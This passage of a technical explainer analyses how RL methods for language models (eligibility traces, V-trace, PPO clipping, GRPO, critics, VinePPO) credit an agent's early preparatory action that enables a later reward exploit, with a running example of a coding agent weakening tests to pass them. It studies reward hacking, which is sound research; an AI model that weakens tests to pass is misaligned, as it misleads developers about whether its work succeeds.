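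An exploratory exploit is a bigger obstacle. Its coefficient is 0, so its reward updates only its own entry at p9. In the ten-step example this happens only once, because with a step size of 0.1 the first update already makes exploiting the greedy choice. If the honest task earned 5 and the agent had already learned that value, the rewards of the first seven exploits would update only the entry at p9.

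After that, honest episodes also raise the estimated value of preparing, as they do in one-step Q-learning. Watkins's rule stops the honest task's reward at p9, but the trace carries the exploit's estimated value back to preparing in the same episode.

Exploratory actions cut the trace even when they are irrelevant. If the agent takes a non-greedy action with probability 0.1 at each of steps 1 to 8, the whole trace survives in 0.9⁸ = 43 per cent of episodes. In the other episodes, the update to preparing uses the critic's estimate at the first exploratory step. On average, these cuts have the same effect as lowering λ from 1 to 0.9 over those eight steps.

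Cutting the trace mostly delays the credit. Suppose every episode includes both preparing and the exploit, and the greedy actions do not change. The estimated value of preparing then reaches half of the exploit's value after about 14 passes, compared with 7 if nothing cuts the trace and 97 with one-step backups. But over 100 steps with this much exploration, a trace goes uncut only once in about 38,000 episodes, so nearly all the credit has to come through intermediate estimates.

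*A New Q(lambda) with Interim Forward View and Monte Carlo Equivalence* points out that methods of this kind bootstrap at every exploratory action whatever the value of λ, so they do not match Monte Carlo learning at λ = 1. It proposes a version that updates during the episode and undoes the appropriate updates when the agent departs from the target policy.

### Traces that can recover

Retrace can also reduce credit too much because it caps each action's ratio separately. Suppose an irrelevant action at step 3 has a ratio of 0.2, the exploit has a ratio of 10, and all other ratios are 1. The product of the ratios is 2, but Retrace caps the exploit's ratio at 1, so preparing receives only 0.2 of the TD error.

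*Trajectory-Aware Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Daley, White and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the Tightrope Problem, which closely resembles learning a preparatory strategy. The agent must take the right action many times in a row to earn a single final reward, and any wrong action ends the episode. Suppose there are ten steps, the behaviour policy acts at random, and the target policy takes its greedy action with probability 0.9. If the greedy action is wrong at two of the last nine steps, a successful episode gives the first action a trace of 1.8⁷ × 0.2² = 2.4 with importance sampling, but only 0.2² = 0.04 with Retrace.

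Their method, *recency-bounded importance sampling* (RBIS), sets the trace k steps after an action to

βₖ = min(λᵏ, βₖ₋₁ρₖ)

The trace starts at β₀ = 1. In the ten-step case above, with λ = 1, it falls to 0.2 at step 3 and returns to 1 at the exploit. After a ratio of 0, the trace stays at 0, so RBIS is no better than Watkins's rule when the target policy is greedy.

The recursion also matters for convergence. A simpler method multiplies all the ratios and caps the product at 1, but Daley and colleagues found a problem with one state and two actions on which its estimates can diverge. They proved that RBIS converges for tabular values.

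They then compared four methods on a 5×5 grid with a short and a long path to the goal, where the action at a single square decided which path the agent took. The behaviour policy was random for five episodes and then mostly greedy. Over 1,000 trials, RBIS at its best λ learned significantly faster than Retrace and two other methods that consider the whole trajectory. Every method learned fastest at a λ below 1, and the method with the simple cap did especially badly at λ = 1. Results on three other grids were similar, but the experiments did not include neural networks.

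### Leaving the trace uncut

Peng's Q(λ) passes the exploit's reward back to preparing even while the exploit is still an exploratory action. Kozuno, Tang and colleagues showed in *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that, if the behaviour policy stays fixed, the learned values converge to those of the best policy that follows the behaviour policy with weight λ and chooses freely with weight 1 − λ.

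In the ten-step example, with the starting policy as the behaviour policy, the value of preparing converges to 9.9 − 8.1λ and the value of skipping to 1 − 0.1λ. At λ = 0 these are Q-learning's values, and at λ = 1 they are the average observed returns. Preparing has the higher value at every λ, but if its reward were −2, its value would be lower than skipping's for λ above 0.875. At λ = 1, the method has the same 1 per cent threshold as REINFORCE.

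A larger λ makes learning faster in return for the bias. Each expected update leaves at most γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ) of the error, which at γ = 0.99 is 99 per cent for λ = 0 and 91 per cent for λ = 0.9. Kozuno and colleagues proved that the bias disappears and the method finds the optimal policy if, after each update, the behaviour policy moves at least a fraction 1 − λ of the way towards the current greedy policy.

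That bias matters less when the alternative is to learn nothing. In one test, a branching tree had a reward of 1 at the far left, 0.5 at the far right and nothing elsewhere, and the behaviour policy went left with probability 0.3 at each step. In shallow trees, one-step learning and Retrace found the larger reward, while Peng's Q(λ) with λ = 1 often did not. In deep trees, only Peng's Q(λ) with λ = 1 learned to reach any reward, and it reached the smaller one. In a tree ten steps deep, the behaviour policy reaches the larger reward only about once in 170,000 episodes.

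On simulated robot tasks, Peng's Q(λ) was usually among the best two methods, and Retrace generally did much worse. With sparse rewards, Peng's Q(λ) beat the alternatives on every task shown. The researchers explain that Retrace has particular trouble with continuous actions because a deterministic target policy almost never matches the recorded action exactly, which cuts the trace at once. The behaviour policy in these tests improved along with the learner, so the results give little evidence about learning from stored data from an agent that seldom exploits.

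### Two kinds of truncation in V-trace

Training on many machines creates a milder mismatch. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, describe a system in which many copies of the agent collect experience and send it to a central learner. By the time the learner uses an episode, its own policy may be several updates ahead. Their correction, *V-trace*, trains state values towards the target

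vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ (cₜ ⋯ cₖ₋₁) ρ′ₖ [rₖ + γV̂(sₖ₊₁) − V̂(sₖ)]

Both kinds of weight are truncated ratios: ρ′ₖ = min(ρ̄, ρₖ) and cₖ = min(c̄, ρₖ), where ρ̄ is at least c̄.

The limit c̄ affects only how fast the value estimates converge. Suppose the two policies are identical and the exploit earns reward for the first time. With c̄ = 1, the whole TD error reaches p1. With c̄ = 0.5, each of the eight steps in between halves the error, so only 0.4 per cent of it reaches p1. The estimate for p1 still converges to the same value, because later updates keep passing the reward back.

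The limit ρ̄ changes the value itself. Espeholt and colleagues showed that V-trace evaluates a policy between the behaviour and target policies, with action probabilities proportional to min(ρ̄μ(a|s), π(a|s)). Suppose the learner now exploits at p9 with probability 0.9, but the data come from the starting policy:

| Limit ρ̄ | Exploit probability in the policy that V-trace evaluates | Value of p9 |
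|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 7.0 |
| 9 or more | 0.90 | 9.1 |

With ρ̄ = 1, V-trace therefore undervalues preparing by 3.6, no matter how much data the learner collects from the old policy. This example is extreme because a lag of a few updates would normally change the probabilities much less. *Learning Expected Emphatic Traces for Deep RL* (2021) notes that the two limits are often equal in practice, so a single setting controls both the speed and the bias.

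### Clipped ratios and rare tokens

Training a language model also involves slightly old data. The model writes a batch of responses, and the learner makes several updates on that batch before it collects another. PPO limits how far these updates can go by comparing each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the response. With ρ as the ratio of the two and Â as the token's advantage, it maximises

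min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit. A token with a positive advantage therefore stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by a fraction ε.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this limit affects rare tokens most. At the usual ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. In the researchers' runs, the tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

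The limit applies to each batch of responses, not to each gradient update. *DAPO* makes 16 updates per batch, all measured against the probabilities at sampling time, and the next batch starts from the new probabilities. A token that starts at 0.01 and reaches the limit in every batch therefore needs 22 batches to pass 0.5. A token's probability can also exceed the limit, because a single update can overshoot it and training on other tokens can push the probability further. If the learner made only one update per batch, every ratio would be 1 and the limit would have no effect.

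A preparatory action may depend on one rare token, such as the name of the test file in an editing command. Clipping slows the rise in that action's probability even when its credit is large. If the action instead consists of several moderately unlikely tokens, the probability of each can rise by 20 per cent, so the probability of the whole action can rise faster. Clipping does not change the sign of the credit, and it has no effect on a token that the model never samples.

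*DAPO* addresses this with *Clip-Higher*, which raises the upper limit to 0.28 but keeps the lower one at 0.2, because relaxing the lower limit would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero. A token with probability 0.01 can then reach 0.0128 in one batch and pass 0.5 after 16 batches instead of 22. Clip-Higher was one of a series of cumulative changes that raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 50 per cent. It contributed two of those 20 points, raising the score from 36 to 38 per cent, and made the model's responses more varied.

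Later work supports the same explanation. According to *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), the tokens that benefit are often transition words that start a new direction in reasoning. The title of *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the lower and upper clipping limits have opposite effects on the variety of a model's choices. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) still describes Clip-Higher as raising the probability of rare exploratory tokens. None of these papers measured a preparatory action whose reward depended on a later exploit.

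### Ratios for single tokens and whole responses

A token's ratio corrects only for the change in that token's own probability, whereas the product of ratios in importance sampling would also correct for changes in what the model does afterwards. Suppose the model that generated the batch exploits in 10 per cent of the episodes where it prepares, and updates on the batch raise this to 12 per cent. Preparing's lead over skipping grows from 0.9 to 1.08, but the remaining updates still use credit based on the old lead. Clipping keeps this error small by keeping the two policies close.

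Some methods use one ratio for the whole response instead. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) trains one model to repair programs and another to write tests that reveal bugs. It divides the complete response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that sampled it, then clips this ratio with separate upper and lower limits. The stated reason for separate limits is that both models get sparse rewards and have to keep exploring.

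The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this ratio is the product of the token ratios. If each token in a 1,000-token response becomes 0.1 per cent more likely, the response becomes 2.7 times as likely, and the ratio exceeds an upper limit of 1.28. All the response's tokens then stop contributing to the gradient, including a preparatory token whose probability has hardly changed. If the limit applies to each token ratio separately, preparing and exploiting can each become 28 per cent more likely, which makes doing both 64 per cent more likely. A limit on the whole response's ratio allows doing both to become only 28 per cent more likely, even if no other token changes.

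Taking the geometric mean of the token ratios removes this dependence on length. In a 1,000-token response, a single token's probability could then rise from 0.01 to 0.9 and increase the mean ratio by only 0.45 per cent. The usual clipping limits would hardly restrict a rare preparatory token, although much narrower ones could. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) class clipping and ratio rules as changes to how much each sampled response counts, separate from changes to how its reward becomes credit. A different ratio can therefore change how quickly a preparatory token is learned, but the advantage still determines whether training makes the token more or less common.

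## How does outcome-only training of language models credit early tokens?

Developers often train language models without a critic. They give each complete response a single reward, compare it with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, and apply the result to every token in the response, so an early token gets as much credit as the last one. A preparatory action becomes more common if it appears more often in successful responses than in failed ones.

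### One advantage for the whole response

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) samples G responses to a prompt, gives each a reward Rᵢ, and computes

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in response i gets the advantage Âᵢ. The rest of the update resembles PPO, with clipped ratios and usually a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. As *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) explains, PPO instead estimates a separate advantage for each token with GAE, which requires a critic.

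Shen and colleagues describe several related methods that also replace the critic with a simple baseline. RLOO compares each response with the average of the others in its group. ReMax compares it with the response the model gives when it always picks the most likely token, and REINFORCE++ uses a global baseline. RLOO is closer to GRPO than it looks, because

Rᵢ − (average of the other rewards) = G/(G − 1) × (Rᵢ − μ)

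Without the division by σ, the two methods give the same credit up to a constant factor, which is 8/7 for a group of eight.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that GRPO gives every token in a response equal credit if the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting. Each token's return is then the final reward, and all tokens share the same baseline. As with REINFORCE, early tokens don't lose credit for being far from the reward, but filler tokens get as much credit as those that decided the outcome.

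Mishra and colleagues also argue that GRPO becomes biased over many turns, because it subtracts the value of the starting state instead of the current one. In the ten-step example, this makes the credit for both the exploit and the honest task at p9 too high by 0.81, so the difference between them is still correct. The bias therefore adds variance but does not change the expected gradient.

### A group of eight

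If a coding agent attempts the same task eight times and passes the tests once, the rewards have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.33. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives every token in the successful attempt an advantage of 2.65 and every token in the failed attempts an advantage of −0.38.

Now suppose the agent weakened the tests in the successful attempt and in two failed ones, where it did not go on to exploit them. Adding up the credit for weakening the tests gives 2.65 − 2 × 0.38 = 1.89. The total depends on which attempts include the step:

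| Attempts in which the agent weakened the tests | Net credit |
|---|---|
| The success only | 2.65 |
| The success and two failures | 1.89 |
| All eight | 0 |
| Two failures only | −0.76 |

This total also determines the update to the agent's choice. If one logistic parameter sets the probability p of preparing, its gradient is 1 − p for an attempt that prepares and −p for one that doesn't. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the terms containing p cancel. If mᵢ is 1 when attempt i includes preparation and 0 otherwise, what remains is

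Σᵢ Âᵢmᵢ = G × Cov(m, R) / σ

GRPO therefore credits preparation according to its covariance with reward across the group. With pass/fail rewards, the credit is positive exactly when preparation is more common among the successes than among the failures. An irrelevant habit that appears by chance only in the success also gets a credit of 2.65, and only averaging over many groups removes this error. When all eight attempts include preparation, comparing them can't show whether it mattered, but the exploit still gets 2.65 if it appears only in the success.

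Honest successes reduce the credit for preparing. If one of the five unprepared attempts had also passed, the net credit would be 0.58 instead of 1.89, and if three had passed, it would be −1. With pass/fail rewards, an exploit gets no more reward than an honest pass, so training favours it mainly on tasks the agent can't reliably solve honestly.

Mishra and colleagues also measured how many independent directions GRPO's gradients contain. When they trained Nemotron-4B on grade-school mathematics with groups of two, four and eight responses, the effective number of directions stayed at about two. Larger groups still sped up learning, apparently by giving a better estimate of the contrast between successes and failures. The evidence is limited because it comes from one model and one dataset, and because a group of two can't produce more than two directions.

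### Groups that all succeed or all fail

If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy. Suppose the exploit is the only way to pass, and the agent prepares it and carries it out in 1 per cent of its attempts. About 92 per cent of groups of eight then contain no success. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on an open model, gives a group size of 32 for its reasoning training. At that size, the share of groups without a success falls to about 72 per cent, and a single success gets an advantage of 5.6, larger than it would in a group of eight.

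Once the exploit works in every attempt, the gradient from these rewards disappears again, so further training on the same task neither strengthens nor weakens the exploit.

Shen and colleagues describe ARPO, a method for training agents to use graphical interfaces. When every attempt in a group fails, ARPO replaces one of them with a stored success from the same task. If that success was an exploit, training could credit the preparatory action many times even though the agent exploited only once.

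### How normalisation can reverse the credit

Dividing by σ removes the scale of the rewards. This doesn't change the sign of the credit within a group, but it changes how much each group counts, which can reverse the sign of the average across groups.

In the ten-step example, a group might have seven attempts that skip preparation and do the honest task, each with a return of 1. If the eighth attempt prepares and then does the honest task, its return is 0.9 and its advantage is −2.65. If it prepares and then exploits, its return is 9.9 and its advantage is +2.65. GRPO therefore gives a loss of 0.1 the same weight as a gain of 8.9, and under the starting policy, groups with the loss are nine times as common as groups with the gain.

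The net credit for preparing, averaged over all possible groups of eight, is about −0.5, which has the wrong sign. Subtracting the mean without dividing by σ gives about +0.6, which has the correct sign. The sign error disappears in very large groups, where σ is nearly constant.

A pure pass/fail reward avoids this reversal because preparing doesn't itself reduce the reward, but adding a small penalty can bring it back. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, reports using length penalties to train different reasoning modes. If preparation makes a response slightly longer, the small penalty could become a large negative advantage in groups whose rewards are otherwise equal.

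GRPO's original objective also divides each response's contribution by its length. Suppose the successful attempt in the group of eight is four times as long as each failure. Each token in the success then has a quarter of the weight of a token in a failure, so the credit for weakening the tests falls from 1.89 to 0.66 − 0.76 = −0.09. The weighted advantages no longer sum to zero, so the five unprepared failures matter too. They make skipping the preparation less likely. If the probability of preparing is 3/8, the total update still makes preparing more likely, but it is only about a third as large as before.

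Dividing by the total number of tokens in the group instead gives each token the same weight. A long response then has more influence overall, but its length does not dilute the credit for a single preparatory token.

### Why many tokens move against their own advantage

The advantage does not fully determine whether a token becomes more likely, because all tokens share the same network. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured each token's probability before and after a single GRPO update. They trained three Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. The probabilities of nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their response's advantage. Successful and failed responses had similar proportions of tokens that became more likely and less likely, and similar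 sizes of change.

The effect largely disappeared when the researchers trained on only the successful responses, which suggests that it comes from interactions between successes and failures. Write gⱼ for the gradient of token j's log-probability, Aⱼ for its advantage, N for the number of tokens in the batch and η for the step size. One small update changes the log-probability of token j by approximately

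(η/N) × (Aⱼ‖gⱼ‖² + Σₖ≠ⱼ Aₖ gⱼ·gₖ)

The first term comes from the token's own advantage, and the sum from the other tokens in the batch. The inner product gⱼ·gₖ is the same interference that can spread an exploit's value between states in a neural critic.

To find which tokens influence each other, Cheng and colleagues approximated the gradients with those of the network's output layer. For two occurrences of the same token, with probabilities pⱼ and pₖ, this gives

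gⱼ·gₖ ≈ (hⱼ·hₖ)(1 − pⱼ)(1 − pₖ)

where hⱼ and hₖ are the network's internal representations of the text before each occurrence. The last two factors multiply to 0.81 if both probabilities are 0.1, but only 0.01 if both are 0.9. For two different tokens, the corresponding factor is usually close to zero. Strong coupling therefore occurs mainly between identical tokens that the model considered unlikely in similar contexts.

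A preparatory action could easily involve such a token. Suppose the name of a test file appears in the one success and two of the failures, each time with the same low probability and in a similar context. The update at each occurrence also changes the name's probability at the other two. The combined effect is about 2.65 − 0.38 − 0.38 = 1.89 in relative terms, so the name becomes more likely even in the failed attempts. But a harmless command that only reads the file can also receive credit this way, if its context has a similar representation.

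### Testing the cancellation hypothesis

Cheng and colleagues' *cancellation hypothesis* is that tokens common to successes and failures receive opposing updates that cancel, while tokens more specific to successes stay reinforced. Training can then favour useful tokens even though every token in a response has the same advantage.

The researchers tested the coupling by removing selected tokens from the training loss and comparing the result with a normal update. When they removed random tokens, the normal update gave the token under study a higher probability than the altered update did in about 50 per cent of cases, as expected by chance. When they removed tokens that were identical to the token under study and that the model had predicted with low confidence, this rose to about 75 per cent. The effect also grew with the predicted strength of the coupling. They used plain gradient descent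 because Adam's first step largely ignores the size of each gradient.

Another comparison supports the idea that updates to tokens shared by successful and failed responses cancel out. Training on only the successful responses mostly reinforced formatting and template tokens. Adding the failed responses weakened these updates and shifted reinforcement towards conjunctions used in reasoning and words with more meaning.

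To check whether the favoured tokens were useful, the researchers estimated their values by Monte Carlo. For each selected token, they generated 256 continuations from just after it and another 256 from just before it, then compared the success rates. They corrected for the chance that continuations in the second set would begin with the same token. Tokens that GRPO had made more likely had higher average values than those it had made less likely, whether they came from successful or failed responses.

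This shows a tendency across many tokens, not accurate credit for each one. At a success rate of 50 per cent, the difference between two averages of 256 outcomes has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. When the researchers tested how the gap in value depends on the amount of data, they plotted it in thousandths. The gap grew with more responses per problem and larger batches, but shrank or reversed when nearly all responses failed or nearly all succeeded. An agent that has just discovered an exploit would often still be failing in nearly all its responses.

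The hypothesis also led to two changes in how training batches are built. One keeps all the responses to a problem in the same update, and the other balances successes and failures. Together they raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks for each model:

| Model | Standard batches | Both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.8 |

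The largest gain partly reflects more stable training, since the standard run had collapsed. Better scores could also have other causes, such as less noisy updates.

The output-layer approximation correctly predicted the direction of a token's change in only about 70 per cent of cases. All the experiments used mathematics problems with pass/fail rewards and responses of at most 8,192 tokens. Coupling between attempts may be much weaker when an early edit to a test file is followed by dozens of tool calls, because the attempts' contexts diverge. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether cancellation picks out an early action whose benefit depends on a particular later one.

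### Which tokens of a long episode enter the loss

An agent's episode alternates between text the model writes and text its environment returns. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that GRPO stays the same when the response is an episode of this kind. Only the model's tokens enter the loss. The reward may arrive only after dozens of exchanges.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes retrieved text from the training loss because that text does not reflect the model's own decisions. The policy gradient also has no term for the environment's choices. When a coding agent weakens the tests and later passes them, training reinforces its reasoning, the edit command and the final submission. It does not train the agent to write the test runner's success message, though that message influences later actions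 because the model reads it.

*Think Fast and Slow* (2026) uses an objective that divides each episode's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens in its actions. A 20-token edit therefore makes up 2 per cent of the loss in an episode with 1,000 action tokens but only 0.2 per cent in one with 10,000. The credit for the edit shrinks as the agent writes more text, regardless of how far the edit is from the reward.

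The system must also match each advantage to the exact tokens that the model sampled. Converting the output to text and retokenizing it can shift the token boundaries. *GLM-5* reports avoiding this by recording the original token IDs during each episode.

### When the agent's context changes

Long episodes may not fit in the model's context, so the software around the model may summarise or delete earlier turns. *ECHO* (2026) states explicitly that GRPO attaches the episode's advantage to each action given the context the model had when it acted. Suppose the agent weakens the tests at turn 3 and submits its code at turn 60, after a summary has replaced the early turns. GRPO gives both actions the same credit, but it credits the edit given the context at turn 3 and the submission given the context that contains the summary.

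The edit gets credit only if the system keeps the early turns for training after they leave the context. A summary that the model writes is also an action, so training can reinforce summaries that mention the weakened tests. If the summary leaves them out, the agent may be unable to tell whether it weakened the tests, and attempting the exploit is then worthwhile only if it weakens them often enough.

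For agents that act on images, *GROW* (2026) splits long episodes into separate state-action samples, so that no training sample contains the whole history. The samples it compares therefore don't start from identical prompts, as standard GRPO assumes they do, but the paper argues that comparing them is still useful.

Published systems also differ in what they keep when the agent is in use. *DeepSeek-V4* describes keeping all the model's reasoning throughout conversations with tool calls, whereas the previous version discarded it whenever the user sent a new message. For its search agent, *GLM-5* describes replacing tool results from before the latest five rounds with a short notice, while keeping the agent's actions and reasoning. This raised accuracy on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, from 55.3 to 62.0 per cent. If the context still exceeds 32,000 tokens, the system deletes the entire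 tool-call history. Under the same rules, a coding agent could still see its edit to a test file after old tool results were replaced, but not after the tool-call history was deleted.

### Which episodes remain in the data

Training can credit a preparatory action only if the episode containing it isn't filtered out. *GLM-5* describes discarding episodes whose oldest part came from a model version too far behind the current one. This limits off-policy error, but it is most likely to remove long episodes, which may have the longest gaps between preparation and exploit.

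The same system excludes attempts that fail because the coding environment crashed. If more than half of the group remains, it repeats valid attempts to fill the gaps. Otherwise, it drops the group. Repeating the only success once would double its contribution before normalisation. If an action caused such a crash but the system attributed the failure to the environment, the action would get neither credit nor blame.

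*DeepSeek-V4* identifies another bias, which comes from restarting interrupted responses from scratch. Shorter responses are more likely to finish before an interruption, so restarting the rest leaves too many short responses in the data. To avoid this, its system saves each token as the model writes it and resumes interrupted responses where they stopped.

### What open training reports describe

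*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that GRPO is rapidly becoming the standard for training agents. Three technical reports from 2026 fit this description, though they can't show what closed laboratories use:

- *Typhoon-S* (2026) applied GRPO to whole episodes of tool use, rewarded mainly for the accuracy of the final answer, and excluded tool responses from the gradient.
- *GLM-5* used GRPO's normalised advantages for reasoning tasks. For coding and search agents, it subtracted the group's mean reward, and its stated objective does not divide by the standard deviation.
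- *DeepSeek-V4* trained separate specialist models with GRPO, then combined more than ten of them into one model by distillation.

*GLM-5* also ended its training with distillation, which credits tokens differently. The student model writes its own response, and a teacher model assesses every token in it. In *GLM-5*, the advantage of a token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

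Suppose a teacher trained with GRPO prepares for the exploit with probability 0.9, and the student does so with probability 0.1. If a single token decides whether the student prepares, and the student samples the token that does, that token gets an advantage of log(0.9/0.1) = log 9, or about 2.2, whether or not the exploit follows. *DeepSeek-V4* instead compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, because the estimate from sampled tokens is noisy. With either method, the student can learn to prepare from the teacher without ever carrying out the exploit.

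## What does a critic add when language-model episodes are long?

A critic can credit a preparatory token whether or not the exploit follows, which GRPO can't do. But in a response of thousands of tokens, PPO's usual settings pass almost none of the final reward directly to early tokens, so their credit is only as accurate as the critic's estimates. Researchers have tried improving the critic, replacing it with sampled continuations, and keeping GRPO but weighting its tokens differently.

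### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With standard PPO, the model's responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The researchers attributed this to two common settings.

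One problem is that developers often initialise the critic from a reward model, which has learned to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Its estimates therefore rise as the response grows, even if the chance of success stays the same. Each rise is a positive TD error, and GAE adds up more of these errors for earlier tokens. According to Yuan and colleagues, training then favours early tokens, and the model learns to stop sooner.

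The other was a λ of 0.95 for both the policy and the critic. Without discounting, the final reward reaches a token n steps earlier with a weight of λⁿ:

| λ | 100 tokens earlier | 1,000 tokens earlier | 5,000 tokens earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹² |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.000043 | 1.5 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.998 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.000045 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 0.95, the critic's targets for early tokens consist almost entirely of its own later estimates, which are biased from the start.

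### Repairing the critic

Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, first freezes the policy and trains the critic on full returns. It then keeps λ at 1 for the critic but uses a lower λ for the policy. On AIME problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, standard PPO scored 5.6 per cent, GRPO 35.8 and VC-PPO 41.9. With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9, although GRPO scored slightly higher on GPQA, a set of science questions.

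After 100 steps of policy training, the AIME score was 20.6 with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. AIME scores also varied with the policy's λ, rising from 34.3 at 0.9 to 41.3 at 0.95 and 41.9 at 0.99, then falling to 29.4 at 1. The ablation labelled as lacking separate λ values also scored 29.4, so it seems to have used λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic. If so, its low score shows the harm of noisy policy updates, not of training the critic on decayed rewards.

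Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, added a λ for the policy that depends on the response's length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. They also borrowed Clip-Higher and equal token weights from DAPO, sampled several responses per problem, and added a loss that imitates correct responses. The full system scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 50 for DAPO and 5 for standard PPO. Removing one component at a time gave these scores:

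| Component removed | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Critic pretraining | 11 |
| Separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| Length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Clip-Higher | 46 |
| Equal token weights | 53 |
| Imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Several responses per problem | 55 |

VAPO did worse than DAPO when any one of its three changes to value estimation was removed. With all three, it matched DAPO's score in 60 per cent as many update steps, but it may not have used less compute, because its updates also train a critic. Some of its lead may also come from its imitation loss, which doesn't involve the critic.

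### A preparatory token thousands of tokens before the exploit

Suppose n tokens, instead of nine steps, separate preparing from the exploit in the ten-step example. With an accurate critic, the credit for preparing is still 0.81. With a critic that can't distinguish prepared from unprepared text, the earlier formula gives a credit of −0.09 + 0.9λⁿ, which is positive only if λⁿ exceeds 0.1. For preparing to get positive credit, the exploit must then follow within 44 tokens at λ = 0.95, or within 229 at λ = 0.99. Under VAPO's rule, preparing must fall in about the last 11.5 per cent of the response if the exploit comes at the end. The first token of any long response receives only about two billionths of the final TD error under this rule.

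At long distances, the credit for preparing therefore depends almost entirely on whether the critic gives prepared text a higher value than unprepared text. If the critic captures only a fraction q of the true difference in value between them, and its average estimate is correct, the credit for preparing is −0.09 + 0.9q, which is positive when q is above 0.1.

The critic's estimate must also rise soon after the state is reached. If it rises only when a test report appears 500 tokens after the edit, then at λ = 0.95 less than a hundred-billionth of the resulting TD error reaches the edit, and tokens shortly before the report get the credit instead.

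Training the critic with λ = 1 makes recognition easier to learn because the final reward is then a direct target for its estimate at every token, including those just after the edit.

VAPO's imitation loss also credits tokens without using the critic. At its weight of 0.1, the loss initially has the same effect as adding at least 0.1 to the advantage of every token in a correct response. This makes preparing for the exploit more likely if such preparation is more common in correct responses than in responses overall, however much later the exploit comes.

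### How well do critics judge individual steps?

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO critics' estimates with the average result of 256 continuations from the same point. The critics were well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in returns. But with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, at most about 65 per cent of the critic's estimates fell within 0.05 of the sampled average. Given five possible next steps, the critic identified the best one at close to the chance rate for most of training. Its errors also grew as the reasoning progressed.

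These results are compatible because a critic can explain much of the variance by recognising which problems are easy, but to credit a preparatory action it has to compare different ways of continuing the same problem. VC-PPO and VAPO improved task scores, which doesn't show how well their repaired critics would make that comparison.

### Estimating value from sampled continuations

VinePPO replaces the critic with fresh samples. A language model can restart from any point in a response by reading the partial text again. At each boundary between reasoning steps, VinePPO samples nine continuations from the current policy and averages their final rewards. The credit for a step is

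Â = r + V̂(after the step) − V̂(before the step)

Every token in the step gets this credit. The value estimates come from completed continuations, so they involve no bootstrapping and are unbiased. The method uses the continuations only to estimate value and does not train the policy on them.

With enough continuations in the ten-step example, the estimated value rises from 0.99 to 1.9 when the agent prepares, then stays flat until the last step. Each action therefore gets the same credit that an accurate critic would give it.

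With nine continuations at each point, the credit for preparing has a standard deviation of about 0.95, compared with 2.7 for a full return. But in 39 per cent of cases, none of the nine continuations from p1 includes the exploit, and preparing then looks slightly harmful on average. If the agent exploited in only 1 per cent of prepared episodes, none would include it 91 per cent of the time. Sampling more continuations gives the agent more chances to find the exploit, but it doesn't estimate the exploit's value from similar states, as a critic can.

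In Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments, most reasoning steps hardly changed the chance of success. On the same hardware, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and in two thirds of the time with a 7-billion-parameter one. Each iteration took up to five times as long with the smaller model and up to twice as long with the larger one, but training needed far fewer iterations. Using nine continuations instead of one or three improved accuracy and shortened total training time.

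### Sampling at only a few points

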